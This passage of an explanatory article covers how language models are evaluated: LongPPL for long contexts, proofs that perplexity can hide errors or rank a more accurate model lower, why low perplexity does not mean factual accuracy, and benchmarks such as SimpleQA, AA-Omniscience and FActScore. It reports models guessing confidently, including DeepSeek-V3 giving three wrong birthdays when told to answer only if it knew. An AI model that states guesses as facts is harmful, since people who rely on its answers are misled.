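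| "the" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | No, distant text hardly helps |
| An unexpected figure | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.9 | No, still too hard to predict |

On LongEval, where the answer tokens are known, the first check alone separated them from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both checks together reached 98.2%. In GovReport, a collection of long US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2 nats.

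Fang and colleagues then calculated plain perplexity and LongPPL for nine models on 50 GovReport documents and compared the scores with three long-context benchmarks. LongBench covers a range of tasks, including questions about documents, summaries and code, while LongEval and RULER rely on artificial ones. Lower perplexity should go with higher benchmark scores, so a useful measure would have a correlation close to −1. The paper reports two slightly different correlations for plain perplexity on each benchmark:

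| Benchmark | Plain perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 and −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 and 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.27 and 0.33 | −0.84 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain perplexity because the nine models do not all use the same tokenizer. The four with the highest perplexity (two Qwen models, Phi-3-small and Yi-6B) have larger vocabularies than the other five, and a larger vocabulary tends to raise perplexity per token. Nine models is also a small sample.

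Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, avoided both problems by training 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer. The models differed mainly in architectural details. After a final stage of training on long texts, they scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on the long-context benchmark HELMET with inputs of 32,000 tokens. Loss at the end of the main training explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-text stage explained only 6%. LongPPL explained 65%, based on a correlation of about −0.81 calculated from the values the paper lists for the 26 models.

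LongPPL still ranked some models wrongly. In 15 of the models, three out of every four layers could attend to only the previous 4,096 tokens. All 15 had a worse LongPPL than any of the 11 models without this restriction, even though one of the 15 had the third-best HELMET score of the whole group.

By contrast, *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that plain perplexity generally tracked performance for methods that keep attention exact, meaning that they do not approximate how each token draws on earlier ones. It suggests that earlier studies found a mismatch because they did not control their comparisons. That may explain part of the result for the nine models, but not the result for the 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues trained under matched conditions.

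### What LongPPL depends on

Using a separate model as the evaluator matters more than which model it is. Fang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for their main results, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did at least as well, with correlations of −0.96 on LongBench, −0.89 on LongEval and −0.90 on RULER. When each model chose its own key tokens, however, seven of the nine scored nearly the same, between 1.64 and 1.68. A weak model that selects only tokens it predicts well excludes the tokens it predicts badly from its score.

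The second check is also necessary, because without it the correlations with LongBench, LongEval and RULER weakened to −0.34, −0.03 and 0.11. Fang and colleagues also tested whether key tokens were just phrases that had occurred earlier in the document. Perplexity on repeated phrases had correlations of only −0.41, −0.10 and −0.05 with the same benchmarks, so repetition does not explain the result.

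LongPPL counts only key tokens that the evaluator predicts reasonably well, so a model gets no credit for predicting tokens that the evaluator finds too difficult. It also needs enough key tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were unstable and occasionally extremely large. On short texts, LongPPL may be worse than plain perplexity. In a comparison of reasoning strategies for Gemma 3 4B, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for plain perplexity, probably because the reasoning chains were too short for distant text to matter.

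The extra predictions make LongPPL slower to compute than plain perplexity. When testing Mistral-7B, Fang and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds per document for plain perplexity, 11.3 seconds for LongPPL with the small evaluator and 56.4 seconds with the large one. But a developer can choose the key tokens once and reuse them for every later model.

The same idea also applies to training. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 training steps, the model reached 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% using the usual loss, but it gained only 1.3 points on LongBench.

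Developers can use LongPPL to plan training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a formula that predicts the logarithm of LongPPL from a model's size and the amount of training on short and long texts. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted larger models' results with an average error below 2%. In a longer run with about 100 billion tokens of long-text training, RULER scores also kept improving, which suggests that LongPPL was tracking a useful ability.

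For short texts, a researcher can sometimes specify the important tokens in advance. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) tested whether differences in perplexity came from the words that should cause them, such as those that make a sentence ambiguous. The models' benchmark scores did not consistently reflect whether this was the case, so a model can get the expected result without reacting to the expected words.

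### A wrong copy with a low perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide an error almost completely. In their task, a model receives a string of bits, such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and then has to copy the string. A single wrong bit makes the copy wrong.

Suppose a model copying a 1,000-bit string gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99 at 999 positions and 0.01 at the remaining one. If it always outputs the more likely bit, its copy will have one wrong bit. Its perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010 if every correct bit had received 0.99. With 10,000 bits and one such error, perplexity falls to 1.0106.

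These numbers alone don't show that a real model makes such errors. The proof that a model must make them relies on a theorem about the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, showed that if the last token of a prompt stays the same, changing a small enough fraction of the other tokens can change a Transformer's next prediction only slightly. For any limit on the change in the prediction, there is a fraction small enough to keep the change within that limit, and this fraction is the same for prompts of any length. In a long enough prompt, a single token is less than that fraction.

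The theorem applies to Transformers that predict each token from earlier ones and use compact position embeddings. Position embeddings encode where each token is, and they are compact if their values stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. According to Veličković and colleagues, most commonly used methods meet this condition, including RoPE (rotary position embeddings).

Veličković and colleagues also assume that the model uses greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs the most probable next bit. Finally, they assume that there is an endless string whose beginnings the model can copy correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1/2. The argument then runs as follows:

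1. Take the first $N$ bits of that string and change one of them.
2. If $N$ is large enough, the change affects too small a fraction of the prompt to alter any of the model's choices. The model therefore outputs the original string instead of the changed one, and gets one bit wrong.
3. The other $N-1$ bits still have probabilities close to those in the correct copy.
4. The wrong bit has a high surprisal, but the proof assumes a fixed upper limit on it, as in a program that never lets a probability reach zero. Dividing by $N$ makes its contribution as small as desired.

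For any positive $\epsilon$, the log-perplexity of the wrong copy is therefore below $-\log(1-\gamma)+\epsilon$ when the string is long enough. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, $\gamma$ is zero and the perplexity of the wrong copy approaches 1, the best possible value.

The paper scores each bit given the model's own earlier outputs, whereas perplexity normally uses the true preceding tokens. This difference does not undermine the result, because if the changed bit is the last one, all the model's earlier outputs are correct and the two methods give the same score.

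The model can also fail without greedy decoding. If it draws each bit at random from its probabilities, the chance that it outputs anything other than the original string is at most $N(\gamma+\epsilon)$. When this bound is small, the model still almost always gives the wrong copy, but a large bound is too weak to predict the output.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on strings of zeros and on the same strings with a final 1. They used a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Google's Gemma 3 4B, which they asked to copy the string. As the strings grew longer, both models' predictions for the two versions became more alike. The probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two versions converged. Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes tried to end the line or its reply too early.

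Pasten and colleagues had found a similar effect in a range of models by giving them a sequence of 190 zeros to continue. Changing one zero at random never altered the next token in 100 trials per model. Changes had the most effect near the end of the sequence and almost none near the beginning. Adjusting the attention mechanism for the length of the input made the models more sensitive to these changes.

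The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, and long strings of zeros are an unusual test. A real model may also stop copying reliably long before the theorem applies. But the proof works for a change to any bit, so a model that meets the assumptions will miscopy many strings. Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL may avoid this problem because it averages over far fewer tokens.

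### When the more accurate model loses

Averaging over fewer tokens does not help with confidence, which affects the score even for a single answer. Veličković and colleagues illustrate this with questions that have two possible answers. A model is right with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. When it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of $\gamma$, so its loss is

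$$L=-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93 nats. The second model makes a third fewer errors but has a higher perplexity, 2.53 against 1.84. Each of its errors adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, while raising its confidence on a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.99 removes only about 0.35.

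The accuracy that a model needs for a given loss follows from rearranging the formula:

$$a=\frac{L+\log\gamma}{\log\gamma-\log(1-\gamma)}$$

These are the accuracies needed to match the first model's loss of 0.61:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70.0% |
| 0.80 | 72.0% |
| 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 0.95 | 81.0% |
| 0.99 | 86.9% |
| 0.999 | 91.2% |

These points form a curve of equal perplexity on a graph. Models above the curve have lower perplexity than the first model, and those below it have higher perplexity. Models between 70% accuracy and the curve are therefore more accurate than the first model but score worse. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed to match the first model's perplexity approaches 100%, because a completely confident mistake has infinite surprisal.

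Underconfidence can reverse the ranking too. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.60 has a loss of 0.551. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.90 has a slightly better loss of 0.545, despite making twice as many errors. Veličković and colleagues say that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, but that holds only when the more confident model is overconfident. For a fixed accuracy, loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

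Real models are more confident in some answers than others, and they choose from thousands of tokens rather than two. Some combinations of loss and accuracy on real data do not fit the formula for any value of $\gamma$. The formula shows that these reversals are possible, but not how often they happen.

### A test under distribution shift

To see whether such reversals occur in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to find their parity, which is 1 if a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Transformers have trouble applying this simple rule to strings longer than those in their training data. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and tested each copy on new strings of up to 16 bits and on strings of 128 bits.

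Perplexity worked well on the familiar lengths. The correlation between log-perplexity and correctness was −0.94, and the model became more accurate and more confident as training went on. On the longer strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy was also one of the most confident, but it had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer who chose a copy by its perplexity on 128-bit strings would have rejected it.

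This change in the test data is a distribution shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike its training data. High confidence can give low perplexity on the training data but much higher perplexity on new data if accuracy drops. The experiment covers only one small model on a task known to be difficult for Transformers, so it does not show how common the problem is in large language models.

### When to use accuracy instead

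One reply is that a probability score is supposed to penalize overconfidence. The model with 80% accuracy and 0.99 confidence is wrong one time in five, although its probabilities imply one time in a hundred. If an office had staff check only the answers with confidence below 0.90, about 20 errors in every 100 answers from this model would go unchecked. The model with 70% accuracy and 0.70 confidence would make about 30 errors, but staff would check all of its answers. Its probabilities are more useful for deciding what to check, even though its answers are less accurate.

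Overconfidence can often be corrected, however. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides loss into calibration error, which the best adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For the model with 80% accuracy, the best adjustment lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.80. Its loss then falls from 0.93 to 0.50 nats, below the other model's 0.61. The correction removes the 0.43 nats of loss caused by overconfidence without changing the model's answers.

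A developer can make this correction by dividing the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant, which is about 3.3 in this example. To choose the constant, the developer needs held-out questions with known answers that resemble those the model will face in use. A constant chosen on 16-bit parity strings might not work on 128-bit ones, so the correction can also fail under distribution shift.

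Accuracy is the better criterion when only the answer matters and all errors are equally serious, as in a program that always takes the model's top choice without using its probability. It can also be the better criterion when the model samples its answers at random. In the two-answer example, the overconfident model would then give the right answer 79% of the time and the other model only 58%, even though the other model has lower perplexity.

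Loss is more informative than accuracy when someone will rely on the probabilities, for instance to decide which answers to check or how much weight to give a prediction. It can also show that small models are improving before their accuracy rises above guessing, as in the Olmo 3 experiments. For questions about long documents, a developer can report accuracy along with loss on the answer tokens alone, so that the rest of the text does not dilute the result. Measuring accuracy requires known answers, and Veličković and colleagues do not offer a replacement for perplexity when the answers are unknown.

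## Why good prediction of text is not factual accuracy

A model lowers its perplexity by matching what people write, some of which is false. The model with the lowest possible perplexity gives a common falsehood a probability that matches how often it appears in the text. Even if every training text were true, a base model that predicts well would make some false statements, because it can learn what a plausible fact looks like without learning every fact. Researchers therefore measure factual accuracy separately, by checking a model's answers.

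### How a common myth gets its share of probability

Expected loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Some of that text states falsehoods, and the preceding words do not show whether a particular text is about to state one. The model with the lowest expected loss therefore assigns some probability to false statements.

Suppose 30% of texts continue the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" with "visible", which is a myth, and 70% continue them with "invisible". If a model gives "visible" a probability of $q$ and "invisible" a probability of $1-q$, its expected loss on that token is $-0.3\log q-0.7\log(1-q)$.

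| Probability given to the myth | Expected loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.389 | 4.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 1.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.795 | 2.21 |

If three in ten texts repeat a myth and the rest state the truth, the model with the lowest perplexity gives the myth a probability of exactly 0.30. A model that gives the myth 0.60 would state it more often than the truth, yet its perplexity is far lower than that of a model that gives the myth 0.01. The more truthful model has a surprisal of 4.6 nats every time a text repeats the myth.

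Suppose 30% of texts on a topic repeat a myth and the rest state the truth. A program that draws tokens at random from the best-scoring model's probabilities will state the myth 30% of the time. A program that always picks the most probable token will state the truth, but it would state the myth every time if 70% of the texts repeated it.

The first premise is a mathematical fact about the logarithmic score, and the second is hard to dispute for any large collection of web pages. The third is often false, because the preceding text gives clues about its source. Suppose half of the texts come from encyclopedias, where 2% state the myth, and half from forums, where 58% do. The overall share is still 30%. A model that distinguishes the two sources can adjust its predictions, which lowers the best attainable perplexity from 1.84 to 1.48. It will now produce the myth only 2% of the time when the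 prompt reads like an encyclopedia.

Better prediction has made this model a more useful source of facts, but only for a user who writes the right prompt. When the prompt is in a forum's style, the model produces the myth more often than before. It has learned which claims appear in which sources, but that doesn't help with errors that also appear in encyclopedias.

### TruthfulQA and the effect of model size

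Lin, Hilton and Evans looked for this effect in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly.

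Two features of the test contributed to this result. The test counted any answer that asserted nothing false as truthful, including evasive or irrelevant replies, and larger models gave more informative answers. The researchers had also chosen 437 of the questions because the largest version of GPT-3 got them wrong.

The trend did not last. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares two DeepMind base models trained with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but trained on much more text, and it had a lower loss. It answered 43.6% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without examples, against 29.5% for Gopher. Neither model had any post-training, so better prediction alone seems to have brought the improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, the base version of GPT-4 was only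 slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of the gain came from post-training.

TruthfulQA is of little use for ranking current models. Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules could correctly answer almost 80% of its multiple-choice questions without using the question text. The Chinchilla result still shows that loss and factual accuracy can improve together, even on questions chosen for their popular wrong answers. Most texts that mention a well-known fact state it correctly, so a model has to learn the fact to predict them well.

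### False statements from true texts

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not stop a language model from generating false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A predictive phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", perhaps along with "salad". But if a model makes up a sentence of this kind, including the name, place and day, the sentence will almost certainly be false. Researchers call plausible false statements like this hallucinations.

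Kalai and Vempala estimated how often a good predictor has to produce false statements. They considered only arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, that a model can't work out from a rule. They assumed that each training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model is calibrated, here meaning that it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text.

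Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of new statements would give birthdays that are missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unfamiliar birthdays, or it would repeat the familiar ones too often. But it can't distinguish the true unfamiliar birthdays from the false ones, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

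For $n$ training documents, the simplest version of their bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible hallucinations}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, provided that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The last two terms are small when there is a lot of training data and far more ways to be wrong than right.

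The bound varies with the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches are unique, a calibrated model will invent about half of its statements about lunches. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. Models still invented them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity to store facts may be one cause. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

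### From classifying statements to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to other kinds of error. They proved that a calibrated base model that does badly at deciding whether a given statement is valid must also do badly at generating valid statements.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the statements in the classification test are valid ones drawn at the frequencies of real text, and half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. To use a language model as a classifier, a researcher counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong and $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false,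 then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that they make up. The proof takes four steps:

1. The classifier accepts some errors. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so the fraction of all errors that the classifier accepts is at most the total probability that the model gives to them.
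2. The classifier also rejects some valid statements, those below the threshold. Their share of real text differs by only $\delta$ from the total probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold.
3. That total covers both errors and valid statements. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest belongs to errors.
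4. The fraction of errors accepted and the fraction of valid statements rejected therefore add up to at most $\text{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$. Each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so the same sum is also $2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}$.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 15% of the statements wrong, at least about 29.5% of the calibrated model's answers will be false.

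Training to reduce loss tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the loss at $s=1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A base model that never makes errors on facts it could not have learned must therefore be miscalibrated, and a simple adjustment would lower its perplexity but cause it to make some false statements.

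For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the earlier bound that includes prompts and the option of replying "I don't know". With 100 million training examples, 20% of them about birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18%. With a million examples, the allowance for chance grows to about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 8%. They also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the minimum could not be much higher than that.

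Unlike a stranger's birthday, some answers can be worked out from a rule, and better models can avoid errors on these. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 failed to apply the rule and answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

### Abstaining instead of guessing

The theorem does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. But such a program would predict ordinary text very poorly. A base model's output contains admissions of ignorance about as often as its training documents do, and people rarely write that they don't know a fact such as someone's birthday.

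The bound also counts errors in replies drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose that "I don't know" has a probability of 0.3 and 365 dates share the other 0.7 equally. A randomly drawn reply would be a date 70% of the time, and almost always a wrong one. A program that chose the most probable reply would answer "I don't know", because each date has a probability of only about 0.002. A calibrated model's probabilities can therefore contain enough information to avoid an error that random sampling would make.

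Post-training can also teach a model to abstain more often than is usual in documents, which may raise its perplexity while reducing the number of false statements. Kalai and Vempala note that OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That exam tested the probabilities the model assigned to four options, not its calibration over statements it generates, so the result illustrates the trade-off but does not prove it. A search tool is another remedy because it can supply facts that were rare or missing in the training data, but the model must still either answer or abstain when the search finds nothing.

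Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". This explains why guessing would persist if developers optimize for such tests, but Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on training.

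### Short questions with one answer

A simple way to test factual knowledge is to ask questions that have one short, checkable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A second language model compares each reply with the stored answer and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 29% correctly but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer 35% of the questions.

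SimpleQA reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. It also combines the two into an F-score, their harmonic mean. With $N$ questions, $A$ attempts and $C$ correct answers, this simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2C}{N+A}$$

Answering one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to its numerator. The attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure, even though most guesses at that confidence are wrong.

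SimpleQA's stored answers can also be wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, removing duplicates, correcting answers and balancing the topics. Any fixed set will become less useful if its questions leak into training data. OpenAI kept only questions that its own models sometimes got wrong, so a score of 38% on SimpleQA does not mean that 62% of a model's everyday factual statements are false.

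### Penalties for wrong guesses

A direct way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model that is right with probability $q$, the expected score of answering is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

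which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. With 0.9 it costs 9, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain, since answering would lose it an average of one point. A threshold of zero gives the usual grading, under which any guess is worthwhile.

Older tests with penalties often did not mention them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated with each question, because the acceptable risk of error depends on the use and the prompt would not otherwise specify it. They also want to add these thresholds to the main benchmarks for mathematics, science and coding, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

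The same approach works in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors, so a developer still has to decide how much an error matters.

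Penalties also have limits, because every wrong answer receives the same one, whether it misstates a film's release date or the dose of a drug. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") leave out other ways to express uncertainty, such as giving a birthday as "sometime in autumn" or asking the user a question.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

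*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies such a penalty to current models. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. This scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

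The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, it is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not to half of all questions.

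Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These were OpenAI's newest models, run at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, gave October rates of 50% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The following table compares four models. Asterisks mark approximate values that Artificial Analysis did not state in these reports but that follow from its other figures.

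| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12%* | 57%* | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2%* | 4% | 46 |

Fable has the highest guessing rate of the four models and the best net score when each error loses one point. It gives more wrong answers than either Gemini model, but its additional right answers more than make up for them. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable's score would fall to about −29, while Argon's would still be about 30. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how serious a mistake is.

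A model can also make fewer errors by declining to answer. One that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero but would be useless as a source of facts. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest guessing rates on the current version, at 8%. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

A model's guessing rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its guessing rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 25 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, still gets 25 wrong and declines 5, so its guessing rate rises to 83% (25 of 30). Reports therefore need to give the rate alongside accuracy or the share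 of all questions the model gets wrong.

The tendency to guess can change greatly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The best net scores were just above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, but for the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones.

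Hallucination rates from other sources may measure something else. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its own figure for Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch. Less than a week later, Artificial Analysis published its figure of 51%. Users can't tell from either number how often the model will be wrong unless they know the questions and the denominator.

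### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a report may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single mark for the whole text is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed FActScore for such texts. A language model first splits the text into short claims. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. A person or a second program then looks for support for each claim in a trusted source, which in their study was Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

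$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

When people checked biographies written by ChatGPT against a source, the source supported only 58% of the claims on average. This average excludes refusals to write a biography, so they do not lower it.

This score measures precision, so a model can score high by making only a few safe claims. A biography with five claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 36 supported claims out of 40 scores 90%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds a measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number $K$ that a reader would want, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If $K$ is 40, the short biography now scores 22% and the long one 90%. Choosing $K$ means judging how much detail readers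 need, and a larger value favours longer answers.

The same paper replaces Wikipedia with Google searches so the method works for more topics. The program, SAFE, agreed with human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76 of them. Automatic checking is therefore about as good as the human checking it replaces, but neither is reliable enough to measure a small difference between two models.

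Checking claims separately also misses errors in how they fit together. A text can list true events in an order that suggests a false cause, or combine true facts about two people with the same name into one life. An "unsupported" claim may also be true, because the source may omit an obscure fact. For claims that no source covers, a researcher can examine the model itself, for instance by comparing the probabilities it gives to matched true and false statements, or by measuring its semantic entropy, which tends to be high when a model is making up an answer. But semantic entropy will be low when a model has confidently learned a common myth, because the model will repeat it consistently.

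## Testing whether a model prefers the true statement to the false one

A contrastive test measures whether a model gives a true statement more probability than a matched false one. Perplexity on true text cannot show this, because it depends only on the words that occur in that text. In contrastive tests, models with similar perplexity have differed in how well they separate facts from errors. The results depend heavily on which false statements the researchers choose. A model that ranks a true statement first may also still write a false one.

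### What perplexity on true text leaves out

Suppose two models complete the sentence "Paris is the capital of":

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "France" | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "Italy" | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity on "France" | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| Ratio of "France" to "Italy" | 1.05 | 35 |

Model A has a lower perplexity on the true sentence than Model B does, but its perplexity on the false sentence is almost the same. Model B's perplexity is clearly lower on the true sentence than on the false one. Contrastive tests measure knowledge of a fact by this difference, so Model B scores higher.

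The probabilities at one position add up to 1, so a model that gave "France" more than 0.5 after "Paris is the capital of" would have to give "Italy" less. A low enough loss on the word that states the fact would therefore show that the model prefers it to any false alternative. But ordinary perplexity averages the loss on that word with the losses on all the others. Even a well-known answer can also have a low probability, because a sentence can continue in many ways, and "Paris is the capital of" might precede "fashion".

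### LAMA and the problem of ranking words

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, an early test of factual knowledge that uses only the rank of the right word. It turns facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranks about 21,000 possible words by the probability a model gives them. A fact usually counts as known if the right word comes first. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22%, so much of BERT-large's score may not depend on information about the particular subject.

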